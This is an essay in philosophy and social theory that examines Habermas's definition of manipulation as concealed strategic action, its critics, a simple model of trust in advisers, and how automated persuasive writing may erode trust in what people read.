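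In a 1980 book on manipulation in politics, the political theorist Robert Goodin counts an act as manipulation only if it deceives the victim and leads to an outcome contrary to what the victim would otherwise have wanted. That suits his subject, the exercise of power, because a government that tricks citizens into doing what they were going to do anyway has gained no power over them. Similarly, Goodin would not say that the third broker manipulated the buyer, who would have chosen the same plan after an honest comparison, but Habermas would. Goodin's condition is sensible if one cares about where people end up, but it leaves out what went wrong if one cares whether their decisions are their own.

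### Guilt trips, kind lies and surprise parties

Suppose a mother tells her grown son, who wants to spend Christmas with friends, that he should be ashamed after everything she has done for him. He knows what she is doing, and she knows that he knows, but he feels guilty and comes home anyway. Most people would call her manipulative, though she has hidden nothing. If they are right, manipulation does not require concealment.

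Habermas distinguishes a reproach that appeals to a norm, which the other person can reject with reasons, from words used simply to wound. If a mother really claims that her son owes her Christmas, he can contest it, and they may end up discussing what grown children owe their parents. If she does not care whether he owes her anything and only wants to move him through guilt, she is acting strategically. Often she is also concealing something, since she could hardly say "you owe me nothing, but I would like you to feel that you do". Many guilt trips therefore have an aim that the speaker could not openly avow, so Habermas can count them as manipulation.

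Some of what is ordinarily called manipulation is not concealed. As El-Sayed and colleagues point out, playing on someone's emotions need not give him a false belief, and guilt can move a person who sees through the performance. They also mention a fitness coach who makes a sound case for exercise while shaming the client about her body, which he can do openly. In Habermas's terms, such people apply open pressure, as a robber does on a larger scale, so his use of "manipulation" is narrower than the ordinary one. This is not much of a problem as long as nobody concludes that whatever he does not call manipulation is harmless. He would still deny that someone moved by guilt or shame had reached an agreement with anyone.

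Kind deceptions raise the opposite worry, that his definition covers too much. A daughter wants her widowed father to move nearer to her and knows he would refuse to discuss it. She invites him to look round a flat in her street "just out of curiosity", hoping he will fall for the garden. Her aim is generous, but it would fail if she admitted it, so by his definition she is manipulating him. I think most people would accept this verdict, though they would blame her much less than the broker. The father thinks they are just looking, while she is trying to get him to move, and he may well be annoyed when he finds out.

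Consolation and encouragement are harder cases. Plot complains that Habermas's lists of the further effects of speech include only harmful ones, such as frightening, misleading or humiliating someone, and leave out consoling, encouraging and giving hope. Most consolation passes the avowal test, since a friend can say "I'm trying to cheer you up" and still succeed. But sometimes stating the aim defeats it. A nurse who chats to a frightened child about his dog while she prepares the needle cannot very well tell him that she is trying to distract him.

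A surprise party is the clearest case of concealed strategic action that hardly anyone would call manipulation. Friends invite a woman to a quiet dinner so that she will walk into a room full of people. They deceive her on purpose, they appear to be making an ordinary invitation, and their plan would fail if they admitted it, so every part of the definition applies.

The avowal test does not distinguish between two reasons why a plan might fail. The burglary plan would fail because the woman would object to it, while the surprise party would fail because it would no longer surprise someone who knew about it, even if they loved parties. In Habermas's example, the speaker expects the hearer to disapprove, but Habermas did not make disapproval part of his definition. Adding it would exclude the party and the nurse's chat about the dog but keep the burglary, the commission and probably the flat.

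A person's approval after the fact is an unreliable test of whether concealment was manipulative. A client who is happy with her insurance plan may forgive the broker when she learns of the commission, and a skilful manipulator can make sure she does. It is safer to ask what she would have accepted beforehand. People generally accept that a friend may mislead them to keep a birthday party secret, but few would accept being misled by someone they had asked for insurance advice.

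Tact is harder to classify. When a guest thanks his hosts for a lovely evening, both sides know he would say so after a dull one, so he isn't really vouching for it and deceives nobody. If he is bored and says he has an early meeting, the hosts believe him, and he relies on that to leave without hurting them. Taken literally, Habermas's definition makes this manipulation, just as it does when a host manipulates a guest with a long story at midnight. Habermas lists that host in the same sentence as the commander who sends his troops into a trap. The definition covers what the two cases have in common, but how much it matters depends on what the hearer stands to lose and whether she would have minded.

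## Illocutionary aims, perlocutionary effects and the dispute over Austin

In 1981 Habermas adapted Austin's distinction between illocutionary acts and perlocutionary effects to his own theory, in a passage that includes the example of the host who tells a long story at midnight. He wanted the distinction to separate communicative from strategic action and to support his claim that strategic speech is derivative. Critics replied that he had changed Austin's terms to make them fit, and he revised his account several times between 1985 and 1996. The revisions affect who counts as a manipulator, because under the 1981 version many speakers who hide nothing would count as one.

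### What Austin distinguished

Austin thought that an illocutionary act, such as a promise or an order, rests on convention and succeeds only if the hearer understands both what the speaker said and how she meant it, for example as a promise rather than a forecast. The act then changes how things stand, as when someone entitled to name a ship gives it its name. Austin did not require the hearer to agree, so a private who refuses to dig a trench has still received an order.

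Austin described perlocutionary effects as effects on the hearer, the speaker or other people. A speaker may aim at them, but Austin did not say that she must, or that she must hide the aim. *Habermas, lecteur de J. L. Austin* (Roman, 2016) quotes some of his examples, such as convincing, persuading, surprising and misleading. Roman notes that Austin was not satisfied with his own classification. Habermas thought he could complete it.

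### Habermas's reading of 1981

A woman tells a colleague that she has given notice to her firm. According to Habermas, she achieves her illocutionary aim if he understands the assertion and accepts it as true. Austin required less of the hearer. Suppose she also means to frighten him, and does. One cannot infer the fright from the report that she told him she had given notice, since in other circumstances the same news might have relieved him. The fright therefore lies outside the speech act, as part of a plan in which she uses the assertion as a means.

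In a second version, the colleague warns her not to give notice. His warning may have the perlocutionary effect of making her uneasy, or of strengthening her resolve if she suspects that he wishes her ill. But if she accepts the warning and stays, Habermas does not count her staying as a perlocutionary effect, even though the colleague hoped for it, because she is meeting an obligation she took on by accepting the warning.

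A speech act also makes clear what kind of act it is. Someone who hears a request knows that it is a request, but someone who sees an acquaintance hurrying down the street can't tell from this why she is in a hurry. The hearer has to guess a speaker's perlocutionary aim from the circumstances, just as the onlooker has to guess the reason for the hurry. Habermas took a stronger idea from the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, that speakers can achieve illocutionary aims only by expressing them and perlocutionary aims only by not admitting them. He found support for it in how we use verbs. We can promise or warn by saying "I promise you" or "I warn you", but nobody can humiliate or mislead a person by saying "I hereby humiliate you" or "I hereby mislead you".

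Habermas therefore defines communicative action as interaction in which all participants pursue illocutionary aims without reservation, and no others. If one of them wants to produce a perlocutionary effect on another, the interaction is strategic, and because she has to keep her aim to herself, it is concealed strategic action. By these definitions, the woman who broke her news partly to frighten her colleague has manipulated him, and it seems that a woman who tells him a funny story to cheer him up has too.

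### Effects that nobody hides

Roman objects that Habermas's account covers only some of what Austin called perlocutionary. People often convince, hurt or amuse one another without meaning to, and they may try to persuade someone for the sake of a cause rather than their own benefit. Habermas left out unintended effects, calling them perlocutionary "in a trivial sense", which is reasonable in a theory of action. Acting for a cause makes little difference either, as the example of the vaccination campaigner shows.

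The requirement that the speaker hide her aim is much harder to defend. A doctor can tell a smoker, "I'm showing you this scan because I want to frighten you," and the smoker may be all the more frightened. The test with verbs does not help Habermas. "I hereby frighten you" sounds odd because saying it does not frighten anyone, not because the speaker must hide the wish to frighten. "I hereby persuade you" sounds just as odd, yet barristers persuade juries who know what the barristers are trying to do. The test separates what a speaker can do merely by saying so from what depends on the hearer's reaction, and a speaker can seek that reaction openly or secretly.

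In 1986, after similar objections from the American sociologist Jeffrey Alexander, Habermas admitted that he had departed from the established use of Austin's terms and caused misunderstandings. He now said that a speaker has illocutionary success in a narrow sense when the hearer understands her, and in a broad sense when the hearer also accepts what she says. He agreed to call every further effect perlocutionary, whether or not anyone hides it. Perlocutionary aims were therefore no longer secret by definition, and Habermas had to specify separately which of them are signs of concealed strategic action.

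In 2009 Plot still accused Habermas of reducing the perlocutionary to manipulation and of moralising the theory of speech acts. The charge of reduction fits the 1981 book much better than the later essays. The charge of moralising has some force if it means that Habermas turned a description of what speakers do into a ranking of better and worse ways to speak. He would reply, as with the guilt trip, that someone who frightens a smoker into quitting, even out of kindness, has not reached an agreement with the smoker.

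Plot also objects to treating a conversation between two people as the elementary form of communication. He prefers a group of three, following the German sociologist Georg Simmel. This matters in politics because a candidate who answers an opponent in a debate is mainly speaking to the viewers. Habermas can describe this, but he has to judge the candidate's dealings with each audience separately. Her answer to the opponent may be little more than a means of reaching the viewers, as everybody in the studio knows.

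### A promise kept with a hidden aim

The philosopher Erling Skjei raised a different difficulty in the journal *Inquiry* in 1985. Habermas claimed to find the standard for communicative action in the structure of language. But if an act is strategic because the speaker secretly seeks some further effect, the standard would depend on her intention rather than on the structure of language, and so would come from the morals of individual speakers.

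Roman, who sides with Skjei on this point, gives the example of a man who promises to help a woman with some repairs at home because he hopes to seduce her. She understands that he is making a promise and accepts it, and he does the work. He differs only in intention from a neighbour who just wants to be useful, since his promise creates the same obligation and he meets it just as fully.

Habermas answered Skjei in the same journal. According to Roman, Habermas conceded that each person decides whether to act communicatively, but insisted that manipulators depend on something they have not decided. The man can use the promise for his own ends only because the woman expects people who make promises to be sincere. Roman is not persuaded. He thinks Habermas adds intention to Austin's account to tell the two kinds of action apart, and then denies doing so.

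A comparison with chess shows how far the objection reaches. A player who loses on purpose makes only legal moves, and nobody could prove from the board that he threw the game without knowing what he intended. But his intention amounts to throwing the game only because the point of playing chess is to win. Similarly, Skjei is right that only the man's intention distinguishes him from the helpful neighbour, and that we cannot identify manipulation from the words alone. It does not follow that our moral views supply the standard by which we call his promise deceptive. Habermas's claim that strategic speech is derivative depends on whether talk has a point as chess does, which the comparison does not settle.

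Skjei proposed dropping Habermas's distinction between communicative and strategic action but keeping his analysis of speech acts, in which every utterance has an expressive, an illocutionary and a propositional part. This would remove the contradiction, but Roman rejects the proposal because it gives up what Habermas cared about most. It would also leave Habermas without a concept of manipulation.

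The revisions can change whether the man with the toolbox counts as a manipulator. Under the 1981 definitions, he is one simply because he has a further aim that he does not mention. Under the later definitions, he is one only if she would have turned him down had he told her about that aim.

### Orders, beggars and bank robbers

Simple imperatives gave Habermas the most trouble. In 1981 he contrasted the flight attendant's instruction to stop smoking, which appeals to a regulation, with a bare "I request you to stop smoking", whose speaker can rely only on her ability to punish or reward the smoker. He said that such a speaker raises a claim to power and not a validity claim, and he treated such imperatives as a separate class of speech acts.

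Open threats do not fit the rest of Habermas's theory. A speaker who says "Do it or else" performs a clear illocutionary act and makes her aim plain, yet she acts strategically, so openness about one's aims cannot be enough to make an action communicative. Habermas also held that hearers understand speech acts by knowing what would justify them, but her hearer understands the threat without knowing of any reason why he ought to comply. Filipiak (2017), in *Strategic actions according to Jürgen Habermas*, reports a related criticism by Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher from whom Habermas took much of his approach to language. Apel complained that Habermas had attended to concealed strategic action and skipped the open kind.

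Habermas gave way, first in his reply to Skjei and then in the 1986 essay, which refers to "my mistake". As a sociologist, he says, he ought to have known that there is no sharp break between power that people merely have and power that others accept as authority. He now regarded the bare imperative as the extreme end of a scale. His example is a child in Lima who says "Give me some money" to a foreigner who has just arrived. Habermas maintains that the foreigner understands the words as a request only because, besides knowing what the child wants, he takes some norm for granted, perhaps that children there may beg from strangers, or just that one should help people in need. A threat entirely replaces the norm only in a case like the bank robbery.

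Authority can also disappear while the words stay the same. Roman cites Austin's example of someone saying "Go and pick up wood" on a desert island. He suggests that if a ship's captain says this to one of his crew before the wreck, it is an order that the sailor must simply carry out. Afterwards the sailor may see no reason to obey. Roman uses the case to argue that Habermas ignores the rank of speakers and treats illocutionary success as something above the social world. This criticism is largely fair to the 1981 book. The scale that Habermas introduced in 1986 does allow for changes in rank, but it measures them by how far hearers accept a speaker's authority, and Austin's conventions often give the hearer no chance to accept or reject anything.

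### Weak and strong communicative action

In his 1996 essay *Some Further Clarifications of the Concept of Communicative Rationality*, Habermas changed his treatment of imperatives again. He now distinguished agreement from merely reaching an understanding. Two people agree, in the strict sense, when they accept a claim for the same reasons. They can reach an understanding when one sees that the other has good reasons from her own point of view, even if he does not share them.

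Suppose a woman announces that she will sign a contract in Tokyo tomorrow. Her listener can count on her doing it even if he doesn't want the contract signed or think it wise. He can reject what she says in two ways, by accusing her of joking or by pointing out that she could not be in Tokyo by then. Similarly, a person who hears "Give me the money I need now" might reply that he can't raise so much so quickly, or that the speaker really wants affection.

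People who coordinate their plans on this basis engage in weak communicative action, like the broker who declares his commission and answers honestly. In strong communicative action they also expect each other to respect shared norms, so a hearer can contest the rightness of what someone says or does. The announcement about Tokyo counts as strong communicative action if the woman makes it as a promise or on behalf of her company, because the listener can then object that she has no legal authority to sign. The demand for money also counts if a creditor makes it, because the other person can answer that he owes nothing.

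Ordinary imperatives such as "Sit down" thus count as communicative after all. But Habermas can no longer distinguish communicative from strategic action by the actors' orientation alone, as he did in 1981, because he describes people in weak communicative action as oriented towards success. Unlike strategic actors, they give up any intention to deceive and want the hearer to accept what they say as true and seriously meant.

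A robber who threatens to shoot, with a loaded gun he is prepared to use, speaks the truth and means what he says, so he appears to satisfy both conditions of weak communicative action. Habermas nevertheless classes threats as strategic because, he argues, the speaker's aim of deterring the hearer overshadows the announcement itself. Towards the end of the same essay, he mentions threats in passing among the utterances on which people can reach a weak understanding, provided the hearer can see that the speaker is serious. The two passages are hard to reconcile, but neither affects the definition of manipulation, because the robber conceals nothing on either reading.

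### Which effects are signs of manipulation

The example of the money and the burglary comes from a 1988 essay in which Habermas first sorted perlocutionary effects into three kinds, a division he repeated in 1996. The woman who has given notice can illustrate all three. She might tell her colleague the news hoping that he will resign too, so that her brother can have his job.

| Kind of effect | How it comes about | What the colleague does or feels |
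|---|---|---|
| Built-in | It follows from the meaning of what she said, once he accepts it | He believes her and stops counting on her help next month |
| Incidental | It depends on him and the circumstances, and she could admit to wanting it | He is alarmed, or relieved |
| Hidden | It comes about only if she does not declare it | He resigns, and her brother applies for his job |

Habermas uses numbers instead of the names in the left-hand column. In his reply to Skjei, he counted built-in effects among the obligations a hearer takes on by accepting a speech act, not as perlocutionary effects. By 1988 he was willing to concede the word "perlocutionary" to Austin's critics, since doing so did not weaken his position. He continued to treat the hidden effects as signs of concealed strategic action.

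According to Habermas, a speaker achieves a hidden effect only if the ordinary speech act succeeds. Roman doubts whether perlocutionary effects need this success. He imagines a teacher who shouts "Be quiet!" at a rowdy class so that the colleagues next door will think he has it under control. The pupils ignore him, but at that moment it begins to snow heavily and they fall silent to watch. The colleagues are impressed, although the order has failed. Habermas's condition is therefore too strong for effects on people who merely overhear. The order must still *look* successful, however, because the teacher would not impress colleagues who could see that the pupils were watching the snow.

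Many speakers who were manipulative under the 1981 definitions are not manipulative under this division. Alarm, relief, comfort and amusement are incidental effects as long as the speaker could admit to wanting them, as the doctor with the scan does. In 1996 Habermas added the case of insults. A man who says "You are behaving like a swine" may not care whether the hearer agrees, because he wants to offend, and the hearer can tell. Insults and threats are strategic uses of language in which the perlocutionary aim is obvious. So openly pursuing an effect clears a speaker of manipulation but does not make her action communicative.

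The same perlocutionary effect may be incidental in one conversation and hidden in another, so we cannot classify effects by kind alone. Suppose a manager tells his staff that the firm may lose its largest customer. If he wants the worry to make them take more care over the next order, he can say so and they may well do it. If he wants it to make them accept a pay cut that he has planned for other reasons, he has to keep that aim to himself. The staff feel the same alarm in both cases, and the news may be true in both.

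Lies are hard to place in the table. If the woman is lying about having given notice, she wants her colleague to believe that she has, and belief in what is said is a built-in effect of any accepted assertion. A built-in effect is therefore free of manipulation only if the speaker is sincere, which is why the revised account of 1986 counts pretended claims, as well as undeclared aims, as signs of manipulation.

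Persuasion is not in itself a sign of manipulation. A canvasser who tells a voter that she is collecting votes for her candidate, and gives her honest reasons, hopes he will form a belief by accepting what she says. She would be manipulating him if she claimed to be conducting an opinion poll but chose her questions to turn him against the other candidate, even if every fact in the questions were correct.

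## Does deceptive speech depend on sincere speech?

A canvasser who poses as a pollster gets answers because most people who say they are conducting a poll are doing so. If too many canvassers used the trick, voters would stop answering pollsters. Habermas made a much more general claim in 1981, that using language to reach understanding is "the original mode of language use" and that the strategic uses are parasitic on it. Austin had already used the word "parasitic" for the promises an actor makes on stage.

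This parasitism thesis is important to Habermas's theory. Roman describes how Habermas uses it to present strategic action as a perversion of communicative action, which should therefore be judged by communicative standards. If reaching understanding were only one use of language among several, people could still prefer honest advisers to manipulative ones. But a manipulator would then be like someone playing draughts on a chessboard, whereas Habermas wants to say that the manipulator violates the standards of communication, like someone cheating at chess.

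Habermas's thesis that deceptive speech depends on sincere speech combines three claims, and each needs its own argument. The weakest is that a speaker cannot use words to affect a hearer unless the hearer understands them. The second is that a deceiver needs hearers who expect sincerity. The strongest is that no language could exist if people used it only strategically.

### Words that have to be understood

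When the woman tries to frighten her colleague by telling him that she has given notice, he has to understand her assertion before it can frighten him. Habermas concludes that a strategic speaker pursues her own success through speech acts that serve understanding, and has no separate way of using language.

Steinhoff (2009), in *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas*, points out that speech can have an effect without being understood. A man can intimidate a stranger by shouting at him in a language the stranger does not know, and not understanding may make the stranger more frightened. But a barking dog could frighten him too, so this exception does little to weaken Habermas's position. Steinhoff accepts that the hearer must understand when an effect comes about through understanding, and regards this as true by definition.

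If illocutionary success requires the hearer's acceptance, as Habermas held in 1981, then insults do not depend on it. Steinhoff points out that someone who hurls an insult has no prospect of agreement and does not need it. If the hearer only has to understand, then insults do depend on illocutionary success, but so do threats, opening bids and honest advice. All of them depend on a shared language, which gives us no reason to call one of them the original use of language.

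The philosopher Allen Wood and the literary theorist Jonathan Culler raised objections of this kind in 1985. Culler pointed out that a command is an illocutionary act, and that someone can issue one purely to get her way. Habermas could answer that a bare command is not communicative because it raises no validity claim. But then a speech act can be illocutionary without being communicative, so even if perlocutionary effects depend on illocutionary acts, it does not follow that strategic action depends on communicative action.

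Steinhoff also doubts that dependence would give communicative action any higher standing. A heart surgeon depends on people who disinfect the scalpels and mop her forehead, but nobody concludes that their work ranks above hers. Habermas can reply that he needs only priority in explanation. We can explain what an assertion is without mentioning lies, but we cannot explain what a lie is without mentioning assertions. This is a good reply for lies and sham opinion polls, but it does not work for threats, since we can explain a threat without mentioning honest advice.

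### Hearers who expect sincerity

Habermas has a better argument that deceptive speech depends on sincere speech. He imagines a speaker who wants to talk an audience into something but lacks convincing arguments. The speaker has to pretend to be convincing them honestly, because his plan would fail if he admitted what he was doing. The pretence works only if the audience supposes that people who speak this way usually mean what they say.

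Steinhoff objects that a deceptive speaker depends on what his audience believes, not on another use of language, and that an honest speaker depends on the same belief just as much. This is correct for a single speech. A swindler in a town full of liars can still deceive a visitor who has just arrived. But the visitor will learn from experience, and it is unclear how long she would go on listening.

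Suppose a hearer consults advisers one at a time and cannot tell which are sincere. She gains 10 if she follows sincere advice and loses 20 if she follows manipulative advice. If she ignores everyone, she gains and loses nothing. When a share *p* of the advisers is sincere, her expected gain each time she follows advice is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20. This is positive only if more than two thirds of the advisers are sincere.

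Suppose a listener gains 10 from sincere advice and loses 20 from manipulative advice. If 90% of advisers are sincere, she can expect to gain 7 by listening. If only 60% are, she can expect to lose 2, so she stops listening, and so does everyone else who reasons as she does. The manipulators then have nobody to manipulate, and the sincere advisers lose their listeners too. Of every hundred people who stop listening, sixty miss advice that would have been worth 10 to them.

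The hearer may be able to check whether an adviser is sincere first, for instance by calling a second broker. If the check costs her 3 and is always right, she can act only on sincere advice.

| Share of sincere advisers | Expected gain without checking | Expected gain if she checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 7 |
| 90% | 7 | 6 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 70% | 1 | 4 |
| 60% | −2 | 3 |
| 30% | −11 | 0 |

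Checking an adviser is worth the trouble only when fewer than 85% of advisers are sincere. A manipulator is therefore safest where nearly everyone is honest, because nobody there checks.

The model supports Habermas's claim that manipulators need reliable speech around them, but it also shows that they have little reason to keep that speech reliable. In a town with a thousand advisers, one who turns from honesty to manipulation lowers each hearer's expected gain by 0.03, which neither the adviser nor the hearer will notice. Nothing in the model keeps the share of sincere advisers above two thirds.

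In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant considers a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing he cannot. Kant asks what would happen if it were a universal law that everyone in need did the same. Nobody would believe such promises, so the man could not borrow anything by making one. This resembles what happens in the model below two thirds, but Kant objects that the man wants a rule to hold for everyone else while he makes an exception of himself. The objection is not a prediction, since the borrower does well as long as few people copy him.

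Habermas's thesis that deceptive speech depends on sincere speech does not show that deception is wrong, because dependence alone is not a wrong. A fare dodger depends on the passengers who pay, but so does a small child who travels free. To condemn the fare dodger, we have to add that he owes the fare. We need a similar premise to condemn a dishonest broker, and Kant supplies one.

### Honesty that pays

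The model does not specify why advice is reliable. It labels advice "sincere" if it is worth 10 and "manipulative" if it is worth −20. A broker who hides his commission but happens to recommend the best plan would therefore count as sincere, although he manipulates his client by Habermas's definition.

Reliable advice can also come from someone who cares only about money. Suppose a broker earns 4 each time he advises a client honestly, and 9 if he sells her a bad plan, after which she never returns. If she would otherwise come three times, honest advice earns him 12 in total. He will advise her honestly on the first two visits and, if he knows the third is the last, cheat her then. His interest in keeping her business makes him reliable on most visits, though he never cares whether she decides freely.

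Economists study such cases with game theory. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a self-interested speaker can convey information even when her messages don't directly affect either party's payoff, and that she can convey more information the closer her interests are to the hearer's. In their model, neither party is oriented towards understanding in Habermas's sense.

The German sociologist Michael Baurmann (1985), in *Understanding as an Aim and Aims of Understanding*, argues that someone may seek agreement precisely because he is pursuing his own ends rationally. A man may talk about housebuilding with no aim beyond enjoying the conversation, but he may also want to settle whether building is advisable, to get a neighbour to help him, or to build only if the neighbour agrees. In these last three cases he can ask which means would serve his end, including which arguments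 his neighbour is likely to find convincing.

Habermas associated this kind of calculation with an egocentric actor who regards other people as opponents. Baurmann thinks the description fits only what he calls an aim-fixated person, such as a builder who considers nothing but how to get his house built and will push his neighbours around if he can. A builder who takes account of everything he values, including his standing with his neighbours, may do best to ask them and accept a refusal. Baurmann also asks why a good argument that changes someone's mind should not count as a cause of the change.

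Habermas can accept part of this, since he never denied that people who seek an understanding have aims of their own. He and Baurmann disagree about a builder who could deceive his neighbour without any risk of discovery. The builder will deceive her if he values only the benefits of a good reputation, but not if he values dealing honestly with her. Baurmann attributes the difference to the builder's values, since he may calculate with equal care in either case. This seems right, but it is awkward for Habermas, who wanted manipulation to involve a failure of reason, not merely a bad choice of values.

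The political theorist James Johnson, whose 1991 article Filipiak discusses, argues that Habermas gives too negative a picture of strategic action because he works out what communicative action is and treats strategic action as the remainder. Filipiak replies that Habermas meant only to establish the place of communicative action, not to disparage strategic reasoning. But Habermas invites Johnson's reading by describing strategic action as a parasite, a word people rarely use without meaning to disparage.

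Heath, who criticized the concept of a validity claim, takes a middle position in his 2001 book *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*. He agrees with Habermas that people do not act only by calculating their advantage. But he abandons Habermas's attempt to explain social order by the binding force of speech acts, and proposes a theory of rational action in which following a norm is a type of action in its own right. On this view, the friend who recommends a car may be honest because friends are supposed to be, without calculating or considering what he could justify in argument. So speakers in the model may be reliable for at least three reasons (an orientation towards understanding, interest and shared norms), and the hearer cannot tell from the advice alone which one applies.

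### Could a language serve only strategy?

If villagers said "the river is rising" whenever it suited them, whether or not it was true, nobody could learn anything about the river from the sentence. A child who heard it as often in a drought as in a flood could not learn what it meant. If the villagers instead always said the opposite of what they believed, hearers would learn to expect a falling river, the words would come to mean that the river was falling, and the villagers would be telling the truth. People who share a language therefore have to use its sentences truthfully often enough for them to keep their meaning.

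The American philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of how people sustain a shared language. In *Convention* (1969) he compared language with other regularities that each person has reason to follow as long as others do, such as driving on one side of the road. By 1975 he held that a population uses a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Its members try to say only what is true in it and tend to believe what others say in it. They keep to the convention because they have a common interest in communicating.

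Lewis's account thus supports Habermas's conclusion that deceptive speech depends on sincere speech, but for a different reason. Strategic speakers could not sustain a language if they were never truthful, but their own interests may make them truthful most of the time. Lewis's account does not require that a hearer be entitled to reasons, or that speaker and hearer seek an agreement that either could reject.

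Habermas found a stronger connection in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Using a word with a constant meaning requires following a rule, and Habermas infers that a speaker can follow a rule only if other people could notice when she breaks it. Having a language would then involve being open to other people's criticism. But a speaker who can be corrected about what a word means need not be willing to defend what she says with it. For example, two armies must both know what "surrender" means for either to demand it, even if they agree on nothing else.

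Habermas also thinks that people learn to use language to reach understanding before they learn to use it strategically. But Steinhoff cites a passage in which Habermas says that children first learn demands as imperatives backed by sanctions, and only later as ones that a norm can justify. A mother who holds a bottle in front of her two-year-old and repeats "here's the bottle" is hardly asking the child to acknowledge claims to truth, rightness and sincerity, though she does have to use the word for bottles and not for whatever suits her. The way children learn language supports Lewis's convention better than it supports either Habermas's account or the view that strategic speech comes first.

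Steinhoff tries to reverse Habermas's thesis. Habermas calls strategic speech derivative because it subordinates ordinary speech acts to a further aim. He also admits that people whose views of a situation are still far apart may at first have to hint at what they cannot yet say directly, and he treats these hints as strategic elements subordinate to the aim of understanding. Steinhoff argues that, by the same reasoning, communicative action must be derivative when it subordinates hints. He adds that people often show that they are serious by means other than words, and that a firm that wrote its letters on pages torn from a comic would not be taken seriously. These arguments show that subordination is a bad test of which use of language came first, but they do not establish that the strategic use did.

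### Apel and the robber who hides nothing

Karl-Otto Apel accepted that communicative action has priority but thought that Habermas had proved it only against deceivers. A deceiver has to make his hearer believe that he is offering arguments, and so implicitly recognises that arguments have a claim on people. Someone who openly relies on force does not need this pretence. Apel asked why a person who has given up concealed strategic action for open force should acknowledge the priority of agreement.

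Habermas relied partly on the lifeworld here. People share so much unquestioned knowledge, he argued, that most everyday dealings run smoothly and open conflict looks like an exception. According to Filipiak, Apel thinks this is false, because people coordinate their actions strategically just as often, and overlooking this leads to an "idealistic fallacy". Even if Habermas were right about how often each kind of action occurs, we would learn only which is more common.

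Apel's own proof begins with someone who defends the view that only power counts. She offers reasons and expects others to judge them as reasons, so the way she argues contradicts what she says. Apel calls this a performative self-contradiction. He concludes that nobody can argue against the rules of argument without relying on them, and he regards this as an ultimate justification of communicative reason. He also considers thinking a kind of inner argument, so a sceptic cannot escape by keeping quiet. Habermas did not accept the claim to an ultimate justification.

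The proof may work against a philosopher who argues for the rule of force, but it is weaker against a bank robber, who only wants the money and isn't defending a thesis. He can plan around the cameras without taking any view on whether the cashier deserves reasons. If someone asks him to justify himself, he may have to stop acting strategically in order to answer, but he can refuse.

Open threats do depend on a kind of reliability, because the cashier will hand over the money only if she thinks the robber may really shoot. If robbers hardly ever carried real guns, cashiers would refuse more often. But robbers maintain their credibility by shooting people, not by seeking agreement. Their threats are perhaps the plainest example of speech whose trustworthiness, in the thin sense that the speaker means what he says, does not depend on an orientation towards understanding.

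### When machines write more of the persuasion

The claim about deceivers therefore holds up best, though without Habermas's explanation of why the surrounding speech is reliable. It is also the claim that matters for persuasion-optimised systems, because they can draw on the trust that people have learned to place in one another's words.

In the adviser model, the hearer's gain from listening depends on the share of messages that are sincere, not on the number of people who write them. Suppose that ninety of every hundred messages of advice are sincere. If automated writing adds thirty-five manipulative ones, the sincere share falls to 90 of 135, which is exactly two thirds, and the hearer no longer gains anything by listening. If honest advisers use the same tools to write proportionally more, the share stays at ninety percent. The effect therefore depends on who gains most from automated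 writing. A manipulator who was limited by time probably gains more than a friend who has one car to recommend.

The model also assumes that hearers cannot tell the advisers apart. Experiments on a related question suggest that people are poor at judging whether a machine wrote a text. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published six experiments in which 4,600 participants read short self-descriptions of the kind people write for job, lodging and dating sites. The participants could not distinguish those written by a language model. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, all of which a language model can easily imitate. Machine-written text may be honest, but readers who cannot recognise it cannot treat its origin as a warning.

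Suspicion lowers trust even when it is mistaken. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2019 that people trusted lodging hosts less if they suspected that a machine had written the host's profile, but only when they believed that the profiles were a mixture of human and machine writing. In a 2023 study of suggested replies in chat, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues found that people came across as more cooperative when they used the suggestions, but less cooperative when their partners suspected them of doing so. Honest writers can therefore lose trust because of what readers have learned to expect from others, as the sixty sincere advisers do in the model.

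Each of these experiments recorded judgements made on a single occasion, with systems that are now several years old. They do not measure whether people's general trust in writing is falling, and they provide no direct evidence about manipulation. Readers may also respond by checking, which in the adviser model makes advice worth having even when only 60% of it is sincere. But this works only if a check costs little, and automated persuasion can raise that cost. A buyer who wants a second opinion on an insurance plan may look for reviews, and the system that recommended the plan may have written those too. If a check cost her 7 instead of 3, it would never be worthwhile. If fewer than two thirds of advisers were sincere, checking would cost more than she could expect to gain from the advice, and if more than two thirds were sincere, she would do better to listen without checking.

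Reputation will probably protect some hearers better than others. A woman who has known her broker for ten years can judge him by what he has done, and he has a reason to keep her as a client. A stranger online may have no past that she can examine and may not expect to meet her again, and an automated adviser can start again under a new name with almost no effort. People with trusted friends and established advisers may go back to them, but newcomers to a city, and anyone with a question too embarrassing to ask a friend, depend much more on the honesty of strangers.

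## Self-deception in communication, and its application to language models

A woman who has known her broker for ten years can still get bad advice from him if he has come to believe his own sales pitch. He has never knowingly lied to her, so nothing in his record would make her suspicious. Habermas calls such cases systematically distorted communication. He drew the concept from his reading of Freud, before he developed his theory of communicative action.

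### Private meanings in public language

Habermas (1970), in *On systematically distorted communication*, treated psychoanalysis as a form of linguistic analysis. When a remark puzzles us, we can usually ask the speaker what she meant, but a psychoanalyst deals with words and acts that the patient cannot explain either. Habermas argued that the analyst can understand them only by explaining how they came about, which takes a theory as well as skill in listening. In this method, which he called scenic understanding, the analyst compares the situations in which a symptom appears with the way the patient behaves towards the analyst, and works back to an early scene that both repeat.

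Freud's 1909 case of a five-year-old boy, Little Hans, illustrates self-deception in communication. Hans refused to go out because he was afraid that a horse would bite him. Freud concluded that he was really afraid of his father, whom he also loved, and had moved the fear onto horses. On this reading, Hans used the word "horse" correctly and anyone could understand his sentences, but the word had also acquired a meaning from his own history that neither he nor his listeners could recognize.

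Habermas described the steps of self-deception in a 1968 book, in a passage that Gross quotes. A child in conflict with someone stronger escapes the conflict by no longer putting the offending motive into words, even to himself. The motive still affects what he does and attaches itself to a substitute. His grammar stays intact because only part of the meaning has become private. Asked to explain his behavior, he gives a false account and believes it. Listening more closely to his words would not reveal the motive, just as it would not reveal to a woman that the man asking her for money wants it for a burglary. The difference is that the man asking for money knows his own motive.

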